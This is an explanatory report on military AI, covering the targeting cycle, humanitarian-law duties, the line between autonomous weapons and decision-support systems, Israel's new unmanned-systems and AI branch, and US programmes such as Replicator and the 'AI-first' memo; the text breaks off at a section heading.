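# Military AI in Israel and Other States: Autonomous Warfare Programmes and Faster Combat Decisions

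## Autonomy, decision support and the steps of an attack

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces, including in weapons, intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. Two kinds of system most directly affect decisions to use force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or plans, but formally leaves the decision to a person. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation mandated by the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, lists both among the uses of AI that concern it most.

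Israel has used such software in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, and in late 2026 it was setting up a military branch for unmanned systems and AI. The United States, Ukraine, Russia and China also have programmes. Public debate has focused on weapons that pick their own targets. The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that this focus has left decision support under-examined, although such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) likewise says that most current military use of AI comes before any weapon fires, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks.

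### The targeting cycle

An attack has six steps, known as the targeting cycle: find, identify, plan, approve, strike and assess the result. The fullest public description is *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting. The Pentagon has since revised the manual, most recently in April 2026, but has not published the new text, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The 2018 edition separates deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare known targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, which they use mostly for targets that turn up during the fighting. It calls the dynamic steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" and "track" cover identification, and "target" covers both planning and approval.

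Before any sensor detects a target, a commander sets objectives and priorities, and analysts study how the enemy's forces fit together. A mobile missile launcher, for instance, belongs to a larger system of resupply vehicles, radars, fuel stores and roads. Suppose the commander has made launchers a high priority, and a drone now films a long truck under trees beside a country road.

At the find step, an analyst receives the drone's video, perhaps with a radar signal and earlier analysis of where launchers tend to hide. The analyst decides whether the truck deserves a closer look, though software may have marked it first. The analyst can pass it on as a potential target, keep watching, discard it or put it on the no-strike list. The analyst may overlook a real launcher, or the software may wrongly mark a timber lorry as one.

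The staff turn more sensors on the truck to get a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed, which the manual calls its window of vulnerability. Analysts judge whether the evidence is good enough. The enemy may have built a decoy to fool them. The truck may also drive behind a hill, and if the drone loses it, the staff usually have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. A similar truck that comes out on the far side could be a different one.

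Planners work from the confirmed location, a list of available aircraft and munitions, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, clear the airspace and make sure no friendly troops are nearby. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which predicts how many civilians the strike will kill or injure and what it will destroy. The estimate depends on what they know about the surroundings. If their records show an empty farmhouse but a displaced family moved in last week, the estimate will be wrong however carefully they calculate it. The US Department of Defense manual warns that planning can take a long time because there are many requirements to satisfy.

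A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the attack. The information they receive is mostly other people's conclusions, such as the identification of the target as a launcher, its coordinates, the choice of weapon and the accompanying estimate. A mistake from an earlier step can therefore look like an established fact.

The strike begins when the order reaches whoever will carry it out, such as an aircrew or the operator of a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target. The crew or operator must keep checking the target, because a bus may pull up beside the truck after approval. Jamming can cut the link, and the weapon can miss. Afterwards, analysts use images of the site to assess whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed, and they may recommend another attack. A burning decoy can look much like a burning launcher,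 and video from above may not show people under a collapsed roof.

In practice the steps overlap. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find and strike a target with what the manual calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The overlap makes it hard to say who selected the target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) describes selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates rather than a single choice. The commander who ranked launchers highly, the analyst who picked out this truck and the officer who approved the strike each did part of the selecting.

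### Three legal duties

Three basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, govern that narrowing. The ICRC sets them out in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017).

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so they may strike the launcher but not an ordinary timber lorry.
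- Proportionality: attackers must not launch a strike if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, so one damaged launcher would hardly justify bringing down an occupied apartment block beside it.
- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, so if the launcher will leave a village in ten minutes and waiting is feasible, they should wait.

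People and objects can change status. A civilian train that carries weapons may become a military objective, and civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A photograph of a vehicle or person may therefore not be enough to determine status; the attacker has to know what the vehicle or person is doing.

The duties also depend on one another. As Sari points out, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verifying the target has to come before weighing civilian harm. A collateral damage estimate forecasts deaths and damage, but the commander still has to judge whether that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage of striking the launcher that day. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC accepts that software can inform such judgments but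 insists that a human must make them.

### Why armed forces want less time

Targeting time is the time from first detecting a possible target to striking it. The most familiar reason for shortening it is that some targets move. A launcher, for example, can fire and drive away before a strike lands. This concern predates current AI systems. In a handbook for commanders, US Joint Forces Command (2002) concluded from experience in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan that time-sensitive targets must be hit quickly. According to Ynetnews' *The first AI war*, an Israeli system produced intelligence during the 2026 war with Iran that let forces target Iranian launchers within seconds of detection.

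Incoming missiles leave even less time to decide. The same article describes software that combines Israeli and American radar and sensor data and chooses within milliseconds which interceptor to fire at which missile, faster than any officer could compare the options.

Drones, satellites, cameras and intercepted communications produce far more material than analysts can review. Ynetnews mentions thousands of hours of drone footage that American software scans for vehicles, people and weapons.

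These reasons support speeding up different parts of the cycle. Having too much footage justifies faster searching, but not giving an officer less time to weigh a strike. Missile defence justifies removing approval of each shot, but its targets are other missiles. A moving launcher is a reason to speed up every step, while a fixed building is one only if something or someone inside is about to leave.

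### Remote control, automation, autonomy and decision support

The absence of a crew does not show that a drone is autonomous, because people may still make every decision. With remote control, an operator somewhere else flies the drone, watches the video and fires. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it.

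Automation means that a machine performs a set task that a person would otherwise do by hand. An autopilot holds a drone's height and a stabiliser keeps its camera on a road, but neither chooses what to attack.

In this report, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks a target without further action by a person. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator marks a truck on a screen and the missile then steers itself onto that truck, even after the radio link has failed. Software that steers the last part of the flight is called terminal guidance. A loitering munition is autonomous if the operator sends it to search a valley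 for half an hour and attack any vehicle that matches the profile of a launcher.

The two attacks could use the same aircraft. The ICRC notes in its UN submission that existing weapons could become autonomous through a software update or a change in military doctrine. This makes it hard to classify a weapon from its appearance or a sales brochure.

Autonomy does not require recent AI either. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service in 1980. As Sari describes it, the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Forces have so far used weapons of this type mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning lets forces use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more places, including much harder cases than a missile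 over the sea, such as a truck on a public road.

An operator who launches the munition into the valley chooses a category of target, and the munition then finds an object in that category. At launch, nobody has verified the particular truck it will hit. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty to verify at that moment, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack. Governments still disagree on how to define these weapons.

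Decision-support systems do not apply force themselves. They combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds or phone signals and present analyses, predictions and recommendations. In the example, such a system might flag the truck, compare it with earlier sightings, propose the nearest aircraft and estimate the collateral damage. It can use the computing power of a headquarters, which is far greater than a munition can carry. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons may use much the same recognition software, but in an autonomous weapon its output can trigger the attack without first going to an officer or anyone else. The legal treatment also differs, because rules on weapons apply directly to autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC nonetheless wants states to legally review decision-support software where it affects how forces use their weapons.

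### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. A munition with a human in the loop finds a truck, sends a picture to an officer and circles until the officer approves the attack. With a human on the loop, it might signal that it will dive in twenty seconds, and then dive if the officer does nothing.

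The April 2026 revision of American doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Both terms describe where a person can step in, but not how much that person knows. Suppose decision-support software has analysed 300 vehicles in a morning and sent three to an officer who must approve every strike. The officer's screen shows one of the three, a truck, in a red frame with the label "launcher". It also shows a recommended missile, an estimate of no civilian casualties, and a warning that the truck will reach a tunnel in ninety seconds. The officer can press one button to approve the strike or another to reject it.

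The officer fully meets the definition of a human in the loop. But the system has already excluded 297 vehicles from further review, identified the truck, selected a weapon and determined whether the farmhouse is empty. The officer would have good reason to refuse if the truck were carrying timber or a family were asleep in the house, but the screen doesn't show either. Ninety seconds may be too short to ask for a second drone. The officer can only trust the recommendation or reject it on a hunch.

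The ICRC calls a person in this position a "human rubber stamp", someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output without considering other reasonably available information. It points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which is stronger under stress. It also warns that where several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread to the others. If the truck were mislabelled, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate would be wrong too, and the officer would see three outputs that seem to agree. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states will come to treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. Even a reliable 90 per cent probability that the truck is a launcher would not establish whether the strike is proportionate.

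*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study of public attitudes, places military AI on a scale from systems that offer options a person can reject to systems that act without real-time authorisation. It notes that time pressure can make oversight more formal than meaningful. The officer with ninety seconds is using a system near the cautious end of that scale but still has little to decide. A ship's captain who switches on a Phalanx in open water, against missiles only, may have more real control while approving no individual shot, because the captain has chosen the place, the moment and the kind of target, away from civilians.

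Better design can give the officer more to decide. In the opinion article *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) objects that control can consist of a checklist or a kill switch that nobody ever touches. One remedy in the article is an interface that makes users confirm through other sources that no civilians are near a target before they can approve an attack. For the truck, that could mean the officer has to open a live picture of the farmhouse before the approve button works, though the launcher may reach the tunnel during the check. The ICRC also suggests software that recognises and tracks civilians and alerts forces to their presence. Such software might have found the family in the farmhouse when the records did not.

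The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) maintain that AI never makes the decision for them and that senior officers review each target individually, Ynetnews reports. This account puts a person in the loop but does not cover how long the officers have for each target or what they can see besides the recommendation.

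## Israel's programme for unmanned systems and AI

Israel's Ministry of Defense and the IDF run the programme together. The ministry funds research and signs contracts with companies, and the IDF decides what it needs and uses the resulting systems. Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir has led the effort in both organisations. As the ministry's director-general, he opened its office for AI and autonomy. He became the IDF's chief of staff in March 2025, and in September 2026 he announced a new military branch for unmanned systems and AI, to stand alongside the air force, the navy and the ground forces.

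### The ministry's AI and autonomy administration

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI* (2023) first announced the office in February 2023. The office opened on 31 December 2024 as the AI and Autonomy Administration, part of the Directorate of Defense Research and Development, known by its Hebrew acronym MAFAT. According to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), it leads research and development in AI and autonomy for every branch of the military, and brings IDF technical units together with universities, arms companies and start-ups. Zamir called it the ministry's first new administration in more than two decades. He said its work would reduce casualties, speed up operations and make better use of resources.

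The call for "better use of resources" reflected a shortage of soldiers. Greenberg (2025) reported in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* that Israel had called up about 360,000 reservists since October 2023, and that a third of them had served more than 150 days. Officials hoped the new office would let Israel fight with fewer people and less money. The shortage continued in July 2026, when Zamir told National Security College graduates that the military was close to the minimum size it needed (JNS, *Zamir*, 2026). He added that the IDF would soon settle on a new structure for robots, drones and AI.

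### A branch that begins as a division

Zamir announced that structure two months later, at a graduation ceremony for naval officers in Haifa. L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch* notes that the ground forces, air force and navy had each used their own unmanned systems and AI until then. The new branch will oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* quotes Zamir as saying the machines will work beside crewed combat teams "or in independent missions".

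In October the IDF chose a commander for a Robotics Division, a brigadier general whom it identifies only by the Hebrew initial "Yud". The division will sit in the Depth Corps, which handles operations far beyond Israel's borders. Fabian's *IDF appoints first commander of new Space Division* concluded that the branch would start as a division under an existing unit, not as an independent branch. It mentions no commander for the branch as a whole or for its planned AI Division.

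The Depth Corps is an odd place for Israel's ground robots, which have worked mostly in Gaza and Lebanon. Zamir considered closing the corps in 2025 before making it responsible for more distant enemies, such as the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq, according to JNS's *IDF chief shuffles seven General Staff positions*. It is unclear why the IDF put the robots under this corps.

In September, JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* reported that Zamir had ordered the IDF to inaugurate the branch on Hanukkah, which in 2026 began on the evening of 4 December and ends on 12 December. On 2 December, Zamir told the ministry's DefenseTech Week conference in Tel Aviv that "we are establishing" the branch. He said it would contain a Robotics Division and an AI Division and would reinforce the existing branches without replacing them. The same day, Weiss's *IDF chief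 warns AI allowing Israel’s enemies to narrow the tech gap* described the inauguration as upcoming.

As of 5 December, no news outlet appears to have reported a ceremony. Weiss says the inauguration was planned for the start of the holiday, while JNS says only that it was planned for the holiday. If it has not taken place, it is a day late by Weiss's account but still on time by JNS's. A ceremony would not show whether the branch has its own budget and staff and a major general at its head, as the IDF's top-level units do.

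### Bina and the computing directorate

The IDF already had an AI division when Zamir announced the branch. It belongs to the C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) and Cyber Defense Directorate, which runs the military's computers, networks and radio spectrum. In December 2025 the directorate closed Lotem, its main software unit, and reorganised itself into five divisions. The AI division, Bina (a Hebrew word for intelligence), absorbed the units Shahar, Matzpen and Mamram, an AI centre of excellence and the school that trains software developers, according to Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* describes Matzpen as the military's largest software unit and the only one that writes command-and-control systems for the General Staff.

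Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* attributes the merger to data security and cost. The IDF trains language models on material from combat, logistics and personnel work, and wanted to do so in one place. It had also tripled its stock of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, since the day before the October 2023 attack. The reorganisation also created the post of "AI scientist". AI scientists will work in brigades and divisions, helping commanders use the IDF's AI software to make decisions.

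One of Bina's first products transcribes military radio traffic, so that a commander can type a question instead of waiting for a status report. Ynet describes the system as finished and says brigade commanders already use it, but Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* describes it as still in development. Arutz Sheva's *מהתרעה על טילים ועד תכנון תקיפות* ("From missile warnings to strike planning") reports a longer list of AI uses that the IDF gave in November 2026, including warning of missiles and drones, spotting movement along the borders, classifying targets, and shortening the time it takes to plan and carry out strikes. Bina also houses an AI research institute that it runs with MAFAT.

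The Jerusalem Post describes AIDF, a reserve unit that recruits specialists from Israel's technology companies. Fabian reports that the directorate set up a unit of reservists after some of them solved problems that regular soldiers had spent months on. Another unit, Alumot, is meant to bring AI tools to front-line troops, according to The Jerusalem Post. The best-known targeting programs, Gospel and Lavender, came from military intelligence rather than the directorate.

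English-language reports call Bina both a "division" and a "brigade" because the Hebrew word *hativa* can mean either, which makes the announcements harder to follow. In November Zamir listed the new branch and the "Artificial Intelligence Brigade" as separate decisions, Israel National News reported. A month later he said the branch would have its own AI Division. He may mean to move Bina into the branch or to create a second AI organisation. If Bina stays where it is, the people who write the robots' software and the people who command the robots could answer to different generals.

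A robotics unit in the Technology and Logistics Directorate buys robots. In August 2026 the General Staff discussed robots at a three-and-a-half-hour meeting, and the unit was told to buy more, The Jerusalem Post reported. Zamir also decided to expand the Multidimensional Unit, a combat unit that tests advanced weapons, to serve as a "technological engine" for the rest of the IDF.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work |
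|---|---|---|
| AI and Autonomy Administration | MAFAT, Ministry of Defense | Research and development for all branches |
| Bina | C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, IDF | AI models, data and software for the whole military |
| Matzpen | Bina | Command-and-control software for the General Staff |
| Robotics Division | Depth Corps, IDF, as a first step towards the new branch | Robots on land, at sea and in the air |
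| AI Division of the new branch | Announced, with no location given | Not yet described |
| Robotics unit | Technology and Logistics Directorate, IDF | Buying robots |

### The Hoshen plan and the money

The IDF is carrying out these changes under Hoshen, a plan for 2026 to 2030 that it intended to start on 1 April 2026. *IDF unveils plan to prepare for future wars* (Shoval, 2026) lists the plan's three principles as being ready for war, restoring the military to full fitness, and preparing for future challenges.

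The published sums are large, but it is unclear from them how much will go to robots. Hoshen draws on a ten-year budget of 350 billion shekels. Levaton's *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* converts this to $111 billion. The five-year plan will use half of it, according to The Jerusalem Post. For comparison, Calcalist reported that the ministry's base budget for 2026 was 143 billion shekels. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu allowed the ministry to sign contracts worth 130 billion of the 350 billion from 2026 onwards. The purchases The Jerusalem Post lists for that money are fighter jets, refuelling aircraft, helicopters, ships, armoured vehicles, munitions and a space project.

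The first purchase was two squadrons of crewed fighters, for tens of billions of shekels, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *IDF to Receive Two New Fighter Squadrons* (2026). Neither the ministry nor the IDF appears to have published a separate figure for the new branch, for Bina or for ground robots. One of the few related sums is about $40 million in contracts that MAFAT concluded with the arms company Elbit Systems in December 2024, which Rozouvan's *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy Administration* mentions in connection with Israel's work on autonomous weapons. Without separate figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the announced transformation the government has paid for.

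### From a field request to a working robot

Ground robots reach the troops through a development hub on an IDF base in central Israel. Its head, Maj. A., told The Jerusalem Post that every robotic system set up during the war had started there. One of the machines that units request most is a converted armoured personnel carrier nicknamed the Iron Beast.

The request came from units that wanted protection for troops moving in the open through areas full of improvised bombs. When a unit asks for help, the hub's engineers meet to find a solution. They can make parts themselves, buy components or bring in an outside company. Units rarely propose the solution, though Maj. A. recalled one that brought a working idea and asked the hub only to integrate it.

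The IDF had thousands of M113s, small and slow American armoured personnel carriers from the Vietnam era, in storage and had planned to sell them for scrap. The hub turned them into vehicles that soldiers can drive remotely, mostly to carry supplies to the front.

Before a machine goes to the troops, the engineers test whether it is safe and whether soldiers can operate it under pressure. Some products that work well in civilian life fail these tests. The engineers also simplify the controls so reservists and 18-year-old conscripts can learn them quickly.

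Production then became the main obstacle. Each conversion takes several weeks. The IDF has several hundred Iron Beasts in service and thousands of M113s still waiting to be converted, and Maj. A. said the hub struggles with production every day. The Jerusalem Post gives no dates for the original request or the first delivery, so the time between them is unknown.

The IDF needs to field new systems quickly because its opponents adapt. Hamutal Meridor, president of the Israeli defence start-up Kela, said at DefenseTech Week that an opponent can work out a response to a new capability in weeks, or sometimes only days. By that estimate, an opponent could counter the Iron Beast in about the time the IDF takes to convert a single vehicle. JNS's *DefenseTech Week*, which reported her remark, adds that the ministry has responded through MAFAT, which now works with some 330 start-ups and other defence-technology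 companies. Amir Baram, Zamir's successor as director-general, also promised more competition and shorter procurement, calling slow bureaucracy "a security risk".

### What the robots do by themselves

The D9 Panda is an unmanned armoured bulldozer that the IDF has used since 2022. The Jerusalem Post calls it "fully robotic and autonomous" but also reports that operators can now control it remotely from tens of kilometres away, up from three to five. The description of the Iron Beast is just as mixed, since troops can operate it remotely, yet the M113s still in the queue are to be upgraded to "autonomous platforms".

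Software takes over some of the work. In a December 2025 talk, Yaron Sarig, head of the AI and Autonomy Administration, showed several unmanned M113s opening a route together and said such systems can work without GPS, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’*. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the state-owned company that makes the unmanned D9, supplies a system for running D9s and M113s as a team. IAI has confirmed that the IDF has used the company's unmanned ground systems in operations, Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*. Another Israeli company, TSG, says its software detects threats and ranks them for the robot. Public accounts give little detail about how much of the driving any of these machines does alone, or what happens when the radio link fails.

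Maj. A. says a person always makes the decision to fire: "We always have a human operator in the loop, especially when pulling the trigger." On this account, a Panda that follows a route by itself is an autonomous vehicle but not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select targets. The Iron Beast is harder to classify, because some reports say the IDF has filled M113s with explosives and used them to destroy targets in Gaza. Such a vehicle is a remotely controlled weapon if an operator drives it to a building and detonates it, but it would be an autonomous weapon if software chose the building.

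Loose use of the word "autonomous" also affects the numbers. Sarig said that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems", a phrase the Israel Ministry of Defense repeated in the title of its *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). His total ranges from drone swarms to ground robots. Only several hundred Iron Beasts are in service, so most of the total must be drones and other small machines, and people probably steer many of those. Calcalist's *Robots of war*, a 2024 survey of the Gaza battlefield, describes robots and "remotely operated tools", such as remote-controlled bulldozers and explosive drones.

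### 122 deaths and three

Zamir's main evidence that the machines work is a comparison of two operations in Gaza City. In his 2 December speech, reported in JNS's *IDF chief announces formation of new AI and space military branches*, he said that 122 soldiers died there in the first stages of the war. When the IDF returned to the area, it sent AI-enabled drones, robots and remotely operated engineering vehicles in ahead of the troops, and three soldiers died, "only one of them in direct combat".

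JNS dates the return to early 2025, which is doubtful because a ceasefire held in Gaza from 19 January to 18 March that year. Zamir's description better fits Operation Gideon's Chariots II, the IDF's large return to Gaza City, which began in mid-September 2025 and ended with another ceasefire on 10 October. JNS does not quote Zamir on the date, so the mistake may not be his. He could also have meant a smaller operation.

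Zamir's two counts are also hard to check. The Times of Israel's running list, *Authorities name 968 soldiers, 70 police officers killed in Gaza war* (2023), puts the toll of the whole Gaza ground offensive at 473. His figure of 122 would be about a quarter of that, which is plausible for the opening battle in the largest city. He separated combat deaths from other deaths only for the second operation, so the 122 may include some deaths from accidents and friendly fire.

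The two figures give a ratio of about forty to one, but the operations differed in length. If the first stage ran from the start of the ground invasion on 27 October 2023 to early January 2024, about twelve soldiers died each week. In the 2025 offensive, three died in three and a half weeks, or slightly less than one a week. The difference in weekly deaths is still large, at about fourteen to one.

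Hamas was also weaker by September 2025. In 2023 its Gaza City battalions were fresh and fought from tunnels and positions they had prepared for years, but they had since lost most of their senior commanders, many experienced fighters and part of the tunnel network. The IDF knew the ground from earlier operations, and its bombing and demolitions had already flattened many of the buildings fighters could use to ambush patrols. The ceasefire also stopped the second offensive before the IDF had taken the whole city, so some of the most dangerous fighting may never have happened.

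The IDF also used robots in the first battle. The Panda had been in service since 2022, and The Jerusalem Post says the IDF used it heavily throughout the war. The comparison is therefore between a battle with some robots and a later one with many more, and almost everything else was changing between the two as well.

Robots very probably saved soldiers' lives. The Jerusalem Post reports that hostile fire has destroyed several of the small robots that units send to look around corners and deal with explosives, and a soldier might otherwise have been in the same place. But Zamir's figures are not enough to work out how many lives the robots saved. A better test would compare deaths per thousand soldiers in units with and without robots, in the same weeks and on similar streets. The IDF has the records for such a study but does not appear to have published one.

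Zamir also said that the new technology had "dramatically reduced" casualties among Palestinian civilians. JNS quotes no figure for this claim.

### Mixed units and the ten-year forecast

The IDF calls its goal integrated human-machine warfare, which Zamir described in November 2026 as crewed units coordinating with unmanned systems to gain an advantage on the battlefield. On a visit to the Lebanese front that month, he said that robots now often enter an area before soldiers do and that more soldiers fight Hezbollah alongside robots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. The IDF has also discussed sending robots first into tunnels and houses that may contain booby traps.

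Armoured forces have more ambitious plans to use robots alongside crewed vehicles. In 2025 Brig. Gen. Oren Giber, then head of the defence ministry's directorate for tanks and armoured vehicles, showed a video set in 2032. In Breaking Defense's description, two crewed vehicles advance with two robotic ones and send them ahead into combat, and the robots launch small drones. A year later Giber's successor, Brig. Gen. Shai Amiel, announced a redesign of the Merkava tank and the Eitan armoured vehicle to build in robots and autonomous systems.

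It is less clear how far the machines will act alone. Calcalist reported that Zamir, while still at the ministry, spoke of mixed units of soldiers and unmanned systems "or even fully autonomous units". The "independent missions" he spoke of in September 2026 could mean a supply run with no soldiers nearby or an attack with no operator. Maj. A.'s assurance about the trigger describes current practice, and a fully autonomous combat unit would contradict it.

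Baram made the strongest public forecast. The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that "all wars may be led by robots in 10 years", although the headline uses "will" instead of "may". Zamir's forecast is slightly more cautious. Fabian's *Zamir says IDF advancing new Space Command, robotics and AI branch* quotes him as expecting AI-powered robots to play a leading role on land, at sea and in the air within ten to fifteen years, "and perhaps sooner". According to JNS, he had first said this at the same conference two years earlier and now considered "perhaps sooner" the most important words.

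Neither man said what it would mean for robots to lead. On the Lebanese front, robots already lead in the sense that they often go in first. Letting them choose where and whom to attack would require a different policy as well as better machines. Both men were speaking to investors and arms companies, at a conference where another official predicted $100 billion in Israeli defence exports over five years.

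Maj. Gen. Hidai Zilberman, who heads the IDF's Planning Directorate and is in charge of Hoshen, was more guarded. He told the same conference that the military must simultaneously be ready to fight now, rebuild what the war has worn out, and prepare for five and ten years ahead. Ben Kimon (2026), in *בכיר בצה"ל חשף* ("A senior IDF officer revealed"), reports that Zilberman thinks it must do this without pretending to know exactly what the future will look like.

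## Programmes in the United States, Ukraine, Russia and China

Similar plans appeared in Ukraine and the United States in September 2026, the month Zamir announced Israel's new branch. On 26 September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, launched a project to replace infantry with robots. Four days later the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, the highest rank in regular use. The American plan has by far the largest budget request, but an earlier US programme missed its target for delivering large numbers of drones. Ukraine and Russia built their drone forces while fighting each other. China has published its aims but has shown little of what its units can do.

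### Replicator

Replicator missed its target of fielding thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them, within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced the programme on 28 August 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) sets out the reasoning. China can field more ships, missiles and troops, so the United States would spread its combat power over many cheap machines and force China to fire costly interceptors at them. Officials said they had learned this from Ukraine, which by some estimates was using up to 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month.

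Replicator was a way to speed up Pentagon purchasing without creating a new office. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work, while the army, navy and air force did most of the buying. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and her speechwriter Sherman, describes the method from the inside. Normally a regional headquarters states a need, the Joint Staff confirms it and one of the services confirms it again, each waiting for the previous office's memo. Those steps and the choice of a system can take one to two years. Replicator's staff instead brought everyone together on a secure call to make the decisions. They began in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems shortly before Christmas.

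The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in 2023, received $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. It kept most of its planned purchases secret but confirmed that they included several small drones and the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. It also chose seven companies to write software for controlling and coordinating these systems.

By Replicator's August 2025 deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until that summer, said "thousands more on contract" were still in production, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when the rest arrived.

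The Pentagon chose the drones quickly, and some were unfinished or existed only as concepts at the time, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate groups of vehicles, and one unmanned boat went out of control when its rudder malfunctioned. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and radio links, which China would probably do in a Pacific war. The Switchblade 600, at about $100,000 each, was also expensive for a drone that the military was supposed to lose in large numbers. LUCAS, an attack drone that the United States sent to the Middle East for the war with Iran, costs about $35,000, according to Ynetnews.

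Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator was meant to change how the Pentagon buys things, and that its approach and funding survived a change of president and party. Asked about its status in December 2025, the commander of US forces in the Pacific said "It's alive," quoting *Young Frankenstein*. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own project, but later budget requests support their claim that its approach and funding survived. However, Replicator did not deliver the promised thousands of machines by August 2025.

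Replicator passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under US Special Operations Command. The programme's second phase, which dealt with shooting down small drones, went to a separate task force. That task force announced its first purchase on 11 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

### The "AI-first" memo

Two days before that purchase, Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo came from the Department of War (2026), a second name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration.

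Three of the projects concern combat. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" ("kill chain" is another name for the targeting cycle). Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two more concern intelligence, including Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The last two give the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models and automate office work.

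The memo treats delay as the main danger. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a funding review. Contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of the AI, which put the Pentagon in conflict with one of its suppliers.

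The memo calls for constant field experiments, with operator feedback within days and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. It orders the department's AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy, how long operations take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not to count wrong identifications. A project leader could therefore report good progress on a system that often mistakes lorries for launchers, unless someone records those mistakes under "mission impact".

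The memo also lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". Exercises and a Pentagon analysis exposed faults in Replicator, which is a reason for caution about treating testing as an obstacle. Field experiments could catch similar faults if units can send a bad system back and nobody counts the rejection as a delay.

### One manager and a $54 billion request

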